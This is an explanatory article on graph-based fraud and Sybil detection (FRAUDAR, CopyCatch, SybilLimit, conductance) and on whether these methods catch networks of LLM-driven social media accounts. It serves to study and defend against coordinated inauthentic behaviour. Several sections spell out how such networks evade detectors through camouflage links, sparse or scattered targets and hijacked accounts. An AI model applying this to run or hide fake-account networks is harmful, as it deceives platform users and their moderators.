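# Graph-based fraud detection and networks of LLM-driven social media accounts: which structural signals carry over and where they fail

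## What does a network of accounts look like as a graph?

Graph-based fraud detection looks for organised abuse in the links between accounts rather than in each account alone. Banks and payment firms use it against money laundering and loan fraud. Social media platforms and academic researchers use it against spam, faked popularity and covert political campaigns. The idea is that a single member of a fraud ring may look ordinary, while the ring as a whole has a pattern of links that unrelated people seldom produce. In an example from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020), one account that changes its username is unremarkable, but a group of accounts that pass the same usernames around is unlikely to be a coincidence.

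Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this idea harder to apply. An operator can now leave most of a social media account's posts and actions to an LLM, making the account LLM-driven. Accounts in earlier networks gave themselves away by repeating one another's words, being active at the same hours or following one another, but a group of LLM-driven accounts need not do any of these things. Whether a method for finding fraud rings would also find such a group depends first on which links it uses.

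### Five accounts, four graphs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and lines joining pairs of them, called edges. In fraud detection, a node is usually an account or a person. An edge may have a direction, as when Ada follows Ben but he doesn't follow her back, and a weight, such as a sum of money or the number of times an interaction was repeated. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. If the edges have directions, its in-degree is the number that point to it and its out-degree is the number that point away from it.

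Suppose a social network and a payment app each have accounts named Ada, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli. Ada and Ben are real people and friends. One fraudster runs the Cara, Dev and Eli accounts.

The follow graph has an edge wherever one account follows or befriends another. Ada and Ben follow each other. Cara and Dev both follow Ada, Eli follows Ben, and nobody follows Cara, Dev or Eli. Ada therefore has an in-degree of 3 and an out-degree of 1, while each of the three fake accounts has an in-degree of 0 and an out-degree of 1. No edge connects the fake accounts to each other, so in this graph they could be three new users who happened to find Ada and Ben.

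In the transaction graph, each edge is a transfer of money. If Ada pays Ben for lunch twice, the graph has two edges between the same two nodes. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), a paper on artificial bank records for training detectors, describes payment data as a directed multigraph for this reason. If Cara sends 500 dollars to Dev, Dev sends 490 to Eli, and Eli sends 480 back to Cara, the three payments form a cycle, which the same paper treats as a strong indicator of money laundering.

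In the contact graph, nodes are people, and an edge means that one person called, messaged or listed the other as a contact. Ada and Ben each name the other as an emergency contact, Cara names Ben, and Dev and Eli name nobody the app can match. *DGraph* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a real graph of this kind from Finvolution, a Chinese consumer lender that asks every borrower for an emergency contact. It has 3,700,550 users and 4,300,999 edges, about one for every 3.2 million possible edges, so any tight cluster stands out. Ordinary borrowers had an average out-degree of 1.73 and fraudsters 0.75, while their in-degrees were similar. The average can drop below one because the dataset leaves out contacts who are not themselves customers. The dataset labels borrowers as fraudsters if they left a loan unpaid long after it fell due and ignored repeated reminders. The gap in degree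 therefore describes individuals and isn't evidence that they worked together.

A co-action network links accounts that did similar things, such as sharing the same web page at about the same time. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, defines a co-action as two users performing the same action on the same target or content, and notes that the two may never have interacted. Cara, Dev and Eli shared the same four links within a minute of one another, so the co-action network joins them in a triangle whose edges each have a weight of 4. Ada and Ben both shared one popular music video, which gives them an edge of weight 1. An analyst would normally discard that edge, because popular items connect people by chance.

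The fraudster leaves no trace in the follow graph, a faint oddity in the contact graph and a clear pattern in the other two. A social platform normally has the follow graph and the data to build a co-action network, but it seldom sees payments. Someone who runs accounts to sway opinion also doesn't need to move money between them, so the cycle, the most incriminating pattern in the example, may not appear among those accounts.

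### Coordination, deception and Sybils

Coordination means accounts acting together towards a shared aim, whether or not they are linked on the platform. Aims are rarely visible, however. Mannocci and colleagues break coordination into actors, actions and intent, and observe that most detection methods work from the actions, because actors can misrepresent themselves and hide their intent. Working definitions also rely on actions. Pacheco and colleagues assume that genuine users act somewhat independently and take a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. This assumption is fair for strangers but poor for people who share a cause, an employer or a favourite band.

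Fans who push a singer's name up the trending list on her birthday, activists who post one slogan at noon, and reporters who all link to their newspaper's scoop within minutes of publication are all coordinating. In June 2020, teenagers used TikTok to organise mass ticket reservations for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stayed away, leaving many seats empty. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign, since it used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. A news event can also set thousands of people posting about the same thing at once without any agreement between them. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) puts much of the weight on disclosure when deciding what counts as strategic deception, so open partisan advocacy or parody would usually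 not count, however well organised.

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018 for deceptive coordination. The current policy of its parent company, Meta, is called *Inauthentic Behavior* and covers deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups under common control, whatever their content or ideology. The coordinated form is an especially sophisticated version in which false identities are central and the operators try to escape detection or pass as authentic. An earlier wording also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since removed that condition, which extends the term beyond politics.

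Coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of one ill-intentioned person running a single fake account, who is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. Graph methods are good at detecting coordination, but the paper reports only limited success so far in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

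In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, a study of the 2023 war, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million tweets and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in total. Of the 191 posts that these groups amplified most, 12 were misleading, and all 12 belonged to three of the groups. Most of the other groups focused on advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One had copied a call for a ceasefire that a Quaker lobbying organisation was promoting on its website, though the researchers suspect that a network of retweet bots may have spread even that. The count of 12 may be low because an LLM sorted the posts first and a human checked only those it had marked as misleading.

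A Sybil is one of many fake accounts controlled by a single operator, as Cara, Dev and Eli are. The term comes from computer security. In the peer-to-peer systems that Douceur studied in *The Sybil Attack*, computers share work and duplicate it to guard against faulty members. One hostile participant who presents many identities can defeat that safeguard, and Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Social platforms have a central authority, but people seldom have to prove who they are to open an account. Sybils coordinate whenever their operator gives them the same aim. Accounts can also coordinate without being Sybils, as those of the Tulsa teenagers did.

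### What a language model changes

An operator with many accounts used to have to either copy one message across all of them, which was cheap but left duplicates for a detector to find, or pay people to write something different for each, which was slow. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of human labour with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

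An LLM can make the same point in a different voice for every account. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) conclude that LLMs have lowered the barrier to abuse that is at once unique, personalised and large in scale. An account with stored memory can also keep up a persona whose biography, opinions and manner of speaking stay consistent for months. Each additional account costs less, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that a single adversary could operate thousands of personas.

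Some of this is still a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African information ecosystems, distinguishes plain botnets, synthetic personas that people still largely direct, and swarms, whose members respond to feedback and act with some autonomy. For a detector that uses links between accounts, the move from botnets to personas probably matters more than the move from personas to swarms, because human-directed personas already avoid duplicate text. Researchers have documented LLM-run networks, including one that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), its accounts could pass for normal individually but behaved very much alike. Yet the groups that Elmas and colleagues found in tweets from late 2023 relied on mass retweeting and copied text, and in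 April 2026 Mannocci and colleagues still considered the effect of generative AI on online coordination unknown.

One way LLM-driven accounts challenge structural detection, which relies on links and shared actions, is by imitating ordinary behaviour. A detector that looks for a lack of independence works only if guilty accounts differ measurably from innocent ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that varied posting rhythms and fitting slang can defeat detectors that look for synchrony, and that operators may later copy the statistical pattern of real grassroots movements. Fraud researchers call this camouflage, the use of ordinary-looking links or behaviour to hide a guilty account among honest ones.

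The other property is deliberately few links. Many methods assume that members of a ring are linked somewhere in the graph, so they can't group accounts that never follow, pay or answer each other. Cara, Dev and Eli already have this property in the follow graph, and only the co-action network revealed them as a group. If they also stopped sharing the same pages, their triangle would disappear too, although some kinds of link are harder for an operator to give up than others.

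### Counting a detector's mistakes

Claims about detection rest on a few standard measures, some of which are misleading because guilty accounts are rare. Recall is the share of guilty accounts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty, which matters most to a moderator with a list of suspects.

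Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them in a hidden network, and a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | In the network | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800 divided by 10,790, or about 7%. More than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly. A detector that flagged nobody would classify 99.9% correctly. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate to 0.08%.

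The cause is the base rate, the share of guilty accounts in the whole population:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same detector would be far more precise where fraud is more common. In the *DGraph* loan data, 15,509 of the 1,225,601 users with a borrowing record (1.3%) were fraudsters, and the detector's precision would be about 51%. In YelpChi, a widely used set of restaurant and hotel reviews, 14.5% of entries are labeled as fraud, and the detector's precision would be 93%. We therefore can't infer much from a fraud-rich dataset about how many innocent people the same method would flag on a real platform.

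Detectors usually give each account a score, and a moderator chooses the threshold for flagging an account. Two measures evaluate the scores without fixing that threshold. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random guilty account scores above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, but average precision does. Average precision is computed by going down the ranking from the most suspicious account, noting the precision so far at each guilty account, and averaging those values. Guessing gives an average precision of roughly the base rate, which is 0.001 on the example platform.

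AUC and average precision can differ widely. Suppose a detector ranks 9,990 innocent accounts first, then all 1,000 accounts in the network, then the remaining innocent accounts. Each network account outranks 99% of the innocent ones, so the AUC is 0.99. But a moderator working down the list would review 9,990 innocent accounts before reaching the network. Precision is almost zero at the first network account and only 9% at the last, so the average precision is about 0.05.

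The innocent accounts that a detector flags are likely to be people who do act together, rather than a random sample of the public. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this by comparing ten state-backed Twitter campaigns with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, a community of security researchers and a random set of users. They scored their classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two (the detector in the table would get 0.14). The classifier reached 0.98 on later activity from campaigns it had seen in training, but fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns and communities, mainly because it raised more false alarms. These tests had at least one campaign for every nine legitimate communities, a far higher base rate than the one account in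 a thousand above. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, list silencing activism among the risks of such errors.

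## How do detectors find accounts that all act on the same targets?

Cara, Dev and Eli left no pattern in the follow graph because each of them followed only one person. Someone who sells followers has to reuse accounts across customers, because each customer who buys 1,000 followers needs 1,000 accounts, and platforms make it hard to open or hijack accounts in bulk. In *CopyCatch*, a paper on a detector in use at Facebook, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) treat this reuse as the spammers' critical weakness.

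The pattern is easiest to see in a table with one row for each follower, one column for each followed account, and a mark wherever a follower follows an account. Most of the table is empty. If we put the seller's accounts in neighbouring rows and the customers in neighbouring columns, the marks form a nearly full rectangle. This is a dense block, a group of accounts and targets with far more edges between them than chance would give. Bought reviews and page likes form the same kind of rectangle, with products or pages as the columns.

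The rectangle's density depends on how many accounts the seller has. *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) considers a seller with *a* accounts who delivers 200 ratings to every product. The density is 200/*a*, so it is 80% with 250 accounts and 10% with 2,000. A larger pool makes the rectangle harder to detect, but the seller has to pay for the extra accounts.

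### FRAUDAR's score and search

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, present an algorithm that looks for the most suspicious block in a graph and keeps working when fraudsters add camouflage. It gives any set S of followers and targets a score:

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of nodes in the set, and f(S) is the set's total suspiciousness. f(S) is the sum of the weights of all nodes in S and all edges with both ends in S. Node weights can reflect outside evidence, such as a dubious profile, and are zero without it. If all node weights are zero and every edge has a weight of 1, f(S) is the number of edges inside the set and g(S) is the number of edges per node.

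Dividing the number of edges by the number of nodes avoids two useless answers. The number of edges alone is always largest for the whole graph, and the share of possible edges that exist reaches its maximum, 100%, for any one follower and a single target it follows.

Suppose 100 accounts all follow the same 40 targets. The set has 4,000 edges and 140 nodes, so g is 4,000/140, or about 29. If each account follows only two of the 40, the set has 200 edges and g is about 1.4, which ordinary parts of a social network easily exceed. The Twitter graph on which Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR has about 18 edges per node overall, counting each user once as a follower and once as a target.

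Scoring every possible set of nodes is impractical because the number of sets doubles with each added node. FRAUDAR instead starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, always choosing the node whose removal reduces suspiciousness the least. It scores the remaining set after each removal and returns the set with the highest score.

If 1,000 ordinary people who each follow three out of 500 other users are added to the 100 accounts and 40 targets, the full graph has 7,000 edges and 1,640 nodes, so its score (edges divided by nodes) is 4.3. The algorithm first removes the ordinary people, who have only three edges each, along with the users they follow. The score rises to 28.6 when only the block of 100 accounts and 40 targets is left. Removing one more account takes away 40 edges and lowers the score to 28.5, and it keeps falling after that, so the algorithm returns exactly the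 block. Removing a node changes only its neighbours' totals, which keeps the running time nearly proportional to the number of edges.

This shortcut can miss the best set, but the set it returns always scores at least half as much. Let S\* be the best set and g\* its score. Each node in S\* must contribute at least g\* through its own weight and its edges to other members, because otherwise removing it would raise the average. Just before the algorithm first removes a member of S\*, all of S\* remains, so that member contributes at least g\*. The algorithm always removes the node that contributes least, so every other remaining node also contributes at least g\*. Adding up these contributions counts each node weight once and each edge twice, so the remaining set scores at least g\*/2. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring set it passed through, so its result scores at least g\*/2 too.

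However, the guarantee applies only to a group's density and doesn't establish that its accounts are fraudulent. A very tightly connected group of enthusiasts can have the highest score in the graph.

### Popular targets and camouflage

Honest accounts can also form dense groups, as when many fans follow the same celebrities. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the FRAUDAR paper, cites research on Twitter graphs in which the most-followed accounts sometimes reach more than half of all users. FRAUDAR therefore gives less weight to edges that point to popular targets. Each edge has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the target's total number of followers or reviews. With natural logarithms, a follow counts for 0.215 if the target has 100 followers and 0.072 if it has a million.

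The weight of an edge has to fall slowly as its target gains followers. If the weight were 1/d for a target with d followers, the weights of that target's edges would always add up to 1, and a target with one follower would count as much as one with a thousand.

Down-weighting targets in this way also protects the score against camouflage. Suppose the 100 accounts in the example also each follow 40 well-known singers and newspapers. The share of their follows that goes to customers drops from 100% to 50%, which could mislead a detector that examined accounts one by one. The score of the original block stays the same. The new edges end outside the block, so f doesn't include them, and the number of nodes in the block is unchanged. The weights inside the block depend only on how many followers the customers have, which the camouflage doesn't change.

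The argument would fail if an edge's weight depended on how many accounts the follower follows, because every added link would then lower the weight of the others. The argument also covers hijacked accounts, whose honest links were made by their real owners. It does not cover the customers' genuine followers, who do lower the weights, but a customer who could attract them at will would have little reason to buy fake ones.

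Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by planting a block of 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They ran the test without camouflage, with random links, with links to popular products and with hijacked accounts. In all four cases, FRAUDAR's F1 for the fake accounts exceeded 0.95 when the block contained at least 4% of its possible links. Links to popular products made sparse blocks easier to find, because the fake accounts linked to the same few bestsellers.

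The sample was very sparse, though, with only about 2,400 honest reviews. A block that is 4% full adds 1,600, so the planted reviews made up 40% of the total. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test on about a million ratings from the beer site BeerAdvocate, where enthusiasts naturally form a dense community. They planted 200 fake ratings on each of 200 products, spread across pools of accounts of different sizes. The best older methods, including FRAUDAR, stayed accurate only when the block was at least 80% full, which meant 250 accounts or fewer. Their own method, which discounts targets that also attract many outsiders, worked down to 12.5%, or 1,600 accounts. Adding the timing and scores of the ratings lowered the limit to about 3%, or 6,000 accounts.

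### How much fraud can stay hidden

Because FRAUDAR's result scores at least half the optimum, no block anywhere in the graph can score more than twice as much as the one it returns. Hooi and colleagues turn this into a limit on the number of fraudulent edges. Take a group of m₀ accounts that serves n₀ customers, and assume that at least a fraction λ of each customer's links are fake. If the returned block scores g, the group can escape detection only if

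fraudulent edges ≤ 2 (m₀ + n₀) × g × log(m₀/λ + 5)

The first part of the formula is the largest total suspiciousness that a block of this size can have. The logarithm converts that suspiciousness into a number of edges. A customer has at most m₀ fake links, and so at most m₀/λ links in total, which sets a minimum weight for each edge.

For 100 accounts, 40 customers, λ = 0.5 and a hypothetical score of 2 for the returned block, the limit is about 2,980 of the 4,000 possible follows. If each account follows two customers, the group has 200 follows, far below the limit.

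The limit can be severe on a sparse graph. In a TripAdvisor dataset with 90,000 reviews among 84,000 reviewers and businesses, 50 fake accounts that together target between 100 and 1,000 businesses must post fewer than 2% of the possible reviews, counting one per account per business, to avoid detection. That averages less than one fake review per business, which hardly anyone would pay for. On a graph with a dense honest community, the block that the detector returns scores higher, so fraudsters can post more reviews undetected. The 2017 paper proves that FRAUDAR can return a fraudulent node only if the tightest core of the fraud is at least half as tight as the tightest core among honest users.

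### A block of 4,031 by 4,313 on Twitter

The largest test used a copy of Twitter's follow graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion edges. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. On average, each follower followed about 2,900 of those accounts, or 68%. With all edges weighted equally, the block has about 1,400 edges per node, compared with 18 in the whole graph.

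Hooi and colleagues checked by hand whether these accounts were fraudulent. They drew 125 followers and 125 followed accounts from the block and mixed them with two control groups of 100 accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged, one chosen at random and one matched to the flagged accounts by follower count. The labellers did not know which group each account came from. They looked for links to malware or scams, obvious bot behaviour, and deletion or suspension by the time of the check, about seven years after the data were collected. They based their labels on profiles and tweets, which FRAUDAR had not used.

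| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 40% |
| Control, matched by follower numbers | 25% |
| Control, random | 12% |

They also searched for tweets that advertised two services for gaining followers, TweepMe and TweeterGetter. Such tweets came from 41% of the sampled followers and 26% of the followed accounts, and from almost none of the controls. Among accounts whose tweets were still available, the figures were 62% and 42%.

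The contrast with the controls is strong evidence that the block came from a trade in followers. It is weaker evidence against any single member, since 43% of the sampled followers showed none of the signs on the checklist. The test also does not show how much fraud FRAUDAR missed. A group of 100 accounts can have at most 100 edges per node, however many customers it serves, so a single run on this graph would return the larger block instead. An analyst would have to remove that block and search again.

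### Lockstep detectors

FRAUDAR ignores when a link appeared. CopyCatch, the Facebook detector, uses timing to separate a seller's accounts from people with similar tastes. It looks for a group of users who liked the same pages, with the likes for each page falling within one short window, and it tolerates members who skip some of the pages. Each page has its own window, so CopyCatch can still find a seller's accounts when orders arrive months apart.

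Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example in which it flags any 20 users who like the same five pages within a week of one another. An operator who had already used all 1,000 of their accounts on the same four pages could then add only about three likes a day to any further page. In February 2013, investigators examined 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch had caught and found that all were deceitful. Only five consisted of fake accounts, while thirteen came from malicious browser extensions that liked pages from real people's accounts. Lockstep behaviour therefore seems to be a sign of common control more than of false identity.

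A decade later, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) used the same algorithm in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* to find paid-for stars on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users can give stars to projects. They searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received 25 or more of the group's stars within 30 days. This found 4.9 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, and a simpler rule for throwaway accounts found another 1.1 million. The researchers argue that sellers can't easily avoid the pattern because they promise delivery by a certain date.

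In a check against a known malware campaign, the two rules together found 81% of its projects. Of the projects still flagged after further filtering, 90% had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Disappearance suggests that something was wrong with a project, but it doesn't prove that its owner bought stars, and He and colleagues caution that their evidence alone would not justify punishing anyone.

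*CatchSync* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) does not use timestamps to find accounts that act on the same targets. It checks whether the accounts that a user follows are unusually similar to one another, in follower numbers and in standing within the network, and unlike the accounts that most people follow. The paper started from 3 million Twitter accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group. In simulations with 3 million nodes, CatchSync's accuracy was 96% without camouflage and between 76% and 79% when half of each fake account's links were camouflage.

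It was 75% accurate on 1,000 Twitter accounts, better than the rival methods. But volunteers had labelled only 173 of the accounts suspicious, so a detector that labelled none of them suspicious would have been 83% accurate.

All these methods assume that a seller's accounts share many targets, but the accounts of BoostLikes, a seller of Facebook likes, shared few. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues set up empty Facebook pages in 2014 and bought likes for them from BoostLikes and three other services. BoostLikes delivered the likes gradually, while the others delivered them in bursts. Its accounts had liked a median of 63 pages each, compared with medians of 1,200 or more at the other three.

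The researchers then ran an algorithm that groups users by the pages they have in common, as CopyCatch does, but without using exact times. On the services that delivered likes in bursts, between 86% and 98% of the accounts it flagged were fraudulent. On BoostLikes only 47% were, no better than chance, because the algorithm also flagged 588 of the 606 ordinary users in the comparison. Some of these errors arose because both groups had liked very popular pages, such as the one for the *Fast & Furious* films. BoostLikes charged $190 for 1,000 American likes, two to three times as much as its competitors.

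### From paying customers to scattered replies

These methods don't depend on what an account writes. If an LLM gave each of the 100 accounts in the example its own biography and style, their 4,000 follows would still form the same block. Dense-block detection should therefore carry over to LLM-driven accounts whose operator sells followers, likes or reviews, since each customer pays for links to a particular target. It should also work against a political operation that inflates the audience of a few of its own accounts. Sellers are most likely to escape detection if they have enough accounts to use each one sparingly. LLMs may make that many accounts cheaper to run, but they don't remove the cost of opening them.

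An operator who wants to spread a message has no customer to serve, so its accounts don't need to act on the same targets. Suppose the 100 accounts each reply to 40 posts, and no two of them choose the same post. They create 4,000 edges, as before, but the set now contains 4,100 nodes and its score is 0.98. More replies don't help a detector, because each one adds a new node along with the new edge, which keeps the score below 1. CopyCatch can't detect the group either, because no post receives more than one of its replies.

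Treating the accounts that wrote those posts as the targets, instead of the posts themselves, would restore some overlap, because many of the replies would probably go to the same politicians and news outlets. But thousands of genuine users also reply to these accounts, and FRAUDAR gives the least weight to links to such popular targets.

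## Can fake accounts be found by who connects to them?

An operator decides whom its accounts follow and reply to, but on a network such as Facebook a friendship also needs the other person's consent. Research on Sybil defence therefore assumes that fake accounts, or Sybils, can befriend one another without limit but will win few friends among genuine users. A link between a Sybil and a genuine user is called an attack edge. If attack edges are scarce, the Sybils form a region of the graph with few links to the rest.

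Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) argue in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* that an account's connections matter more for detection now that generative AI can produce convincing profiles and posts. The operator of a fake account chooses what it posts but has little control over which links it forms, because the recipient of a request decides whether to accept it.

### Random walks from a trusted user

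A random walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current account. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) shows that in a network with *n* genuine users and *g* attack edges, a walk of *w* steps from a random genuine user crosses an attack edge with a probability of at most *gw*/*n*.

In the simple case where everyone has the same number of friends, the walker is equally likely to be at any of the *n* genuine accounts, so the chance that its next step uses a particular attack edge is at most 1/*n*. With *g* attack edges and *w* steps, the chance that a walk reaches a Sybil is therefore at most *gw*/*n*. For a million genuine users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is 2%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of Sybils.

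Yu and his co-authors used this result in SybilGuard (2006) and its replacement, SybilLimit (2008). They designed both for peer-to-peer systems, where no central operator can vouch for anyone and each member has to judge the others. In SybilLimit, a genuine user V who wants to check an account S takes about √*m* random walks, where *m* is the number of links among genuine users. V records the last link each walk crossed, called the walk's tail. S does the same, and V accepts S if their lists have a tail in common.

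The walks have to be long enough to forget where they started, a length called the mixing time, *t*. SybilLimit assumes that *t* is small among genuine users and grows only with the logarithm of their number, so that 20 or 30 steps are enough for a million people. Each tail is then equally likely to be any of the *m* links. If S is genuine, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − 1/√*m*)^√*m* ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

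This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Making the lists one and a half times as long raises the chance of a match to 89%. A Sybil's walks mostly end among other Sybils, so its tails rarely match V's.

Some Sybils still get through, in two ways. Up to a fraction *gt*/*n* of V's own walks stray into the Sybil region, where the operator can match their tails with as many accounts as it likes. SybilLimit therefore lets each tail vouch for only about *n*/√*m* accounts, which is enough to cover all the genuine users. The stray tails can then admit about

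(*gt*/*n*) × √*m* × (*n*/√*m*) = *gt* Sybils

Walks that start from Sybils can also cross into the genuine region. SybilLimit caps the number of tails they leave there at about *gt*√*m*, and each has a 1/√*m* chance of being on V's list, so V accepts about *gt* more Sybils. The total is proportional to *gt*, or to *t* per attack edge. Since *t* grows like log *n*, where *n* is the number of genuine users, the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge grows no faster than log *n*, written O(log *n*).

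In tests on networks of 100,000 to a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of genuine users and 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge. No method that relies on mixing time alone can do much better, because a few extra accounts behind each attack edge hardly change the mixing time.

The guarantee holds only if *g*, the number of attack edges, is well below *n*/*t*, which is 50,000 for a million users and 20 steps. It also depends on trust between linked users. Yu had in mind people who know each other and have exchanged a cryptographic key in person, and he warns that ordinary Facebook friendships carry too little trust.

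SybilRank (2012) adapted the approach for platforms that can see their whole graph. It starts short walks from several users known to be genuine, divides the visits each account receives by its number of friends, and ranks all accounts by the result. On the Spanish network Tuenti, it found large clusters of Sybils shaped like stars, meshes and trees, with few links to genuine users.

However, genuine users do not form one evenly connected group. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) ran SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods on an artificial network with two communities of 256 accounts. All four ranked accounts in the trusted account's community above those in the other. These methods can therefore have trouble telling a Sybil from a genuine user in a different town or language group.

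### How many attack edges hide a group

Conductance measures how closed a group is. For a set S of accounts,

φ(S) = |cut(S)| / vol(S)

Here cut(S) is the set of links with one end inside S and the other outside, and vol(S) is the sum of the members' degrees. Ten accounts that have all befriended one another have 45 internal links, which contribute 90 endpoints. If they also have 10 links to outsiders, vol(S) is 100 and the conductance is 0.1. Without any internal links it would be 1. Conductance is also the chance that a random walker leaves the group on the next step if it is equally likely to be at any of the group's link endpoints. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group with at most half of all link endpoints. Random walks tend to stay inside a group with low conductance for many steps, so low conductance goes with a long mixing time.

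Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, a review of Sybil defences, asked how many attack edges it takes before a structural property no longer reveals Sybils. In their model, the Sybil region is an exact copy of the genuine network, which has *m* links. Fake accounts send requests mainly to popular users, who accept each one with a fixed probability.

| Property | Attack edges that defeat it |
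|---|---|
| Degree distribution (how many accounts have each number of friends) | 0 |
| Diameter (the longest distance between two accounts) | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient (how often two friends of the same account are friends) | 0, and it stays similar up to *m* |
| Conductance | about φ × *m* × log(1/φ), where φ is the genuine network's conductance |

A fake network that copies a real one has the same degree distribution, and joining the two with a single link at most roughly doubles the diameter. Links between fake and real accounts, called attack edges, lower clustering only by a constant factor. Clustering coefficients vary far more than that across real networks, from 0.09 for Yahoo's messenger to 0.79 for film actors who have worked together, so an analyst can't tell what value would be normal.

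Conductance is much harder to disguise. One test network, a 2007 snapshot of Facebook users in New Orleans, had 63,392 people, 816,886 links and a conductance of 0.020. With natural logarithms, the formula in the table gives about 64,000 attack edges for this network. When the model added 8,119, the network's conductance fell to 0.005, which made the copy detectable, but with 81,434 it was back at 0.020. The Sybil region's own conductance was then about 0.047, so some groups of genuine users were more closed than the Sybils were.

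No structural method can detect what Alvisi and colleagues call the perfect attack, in which some existing accounts become Sybils but no link changes, so every measurement of the graph would stay the same. Hijacked accounts come close to this case, since their friendships are real. The browser extensions that CopyCatch exposed on Facebook would have been invisible in the friendship graph, but they left a clear pattern in the graph of page likes.

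### The Sybils of Renren

Researchers had tested these defences mostly by adding artificial Sybils to real networks. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied real Sybils in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users, gave them its records of about 660,000 Sybils. Renren had caught about 560,000 of these since 2008 using older methods such as spam filters and user reports, and the researchers' own detector had caught the other 100,000.

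Most of these accounts had no link to any other Sybil (over 70% according to the paper's introduction, 80% according to its analysis and conclusion). The Sybils that did have such links formed 7,094 separate components, or groups of accounts connected directly or through other members. Of these, 98% had fewer than ten members, but one had 63,541.

That component had 134,941 internal links and 9,848,881 attack edges, which led to about 6.5 million different users. Its conductance is therefore

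9,848,881 / (2 × 134,941 + 9,848,881) ≈ 0.97

In this group, 97% of link endpoints belong to links that leave it, a conductance of 0.97, so a random walk that entered would almost always leave on the next step. A random selection of 63,541 users from a network of 120 million would have only slightly higher conductance. The next four largest components had conductances between 0.98 and 0.99, whereas Sybil defences look for groups with conductance close to zero.

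Yang and colleagues also asked whether operators had created the links between Sybils on purpose, to make their accounts look established. If so, each account should have linked to other Sybils before approaching genuine users. For 1,000 random members of the large component, the links to other Sybils were scattered almost evenly through the order in which the accounts made friends. More than a third of the members had only one Sybil friend. The links probably formed by accident, because commercial tools for running Sybils looked for popular users to befriend, successful Sybils had become popular, and Sybils accepted nearly every request.

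The dataset may understate how many Sybils were in tight groups. The researchers' detector flagged accounts whose friends did not know one another, so it would have missed a cluster of Sybils who were all friends. This bias can't explain the whole result, though, because Renren had caught most of the accounts in other ways.

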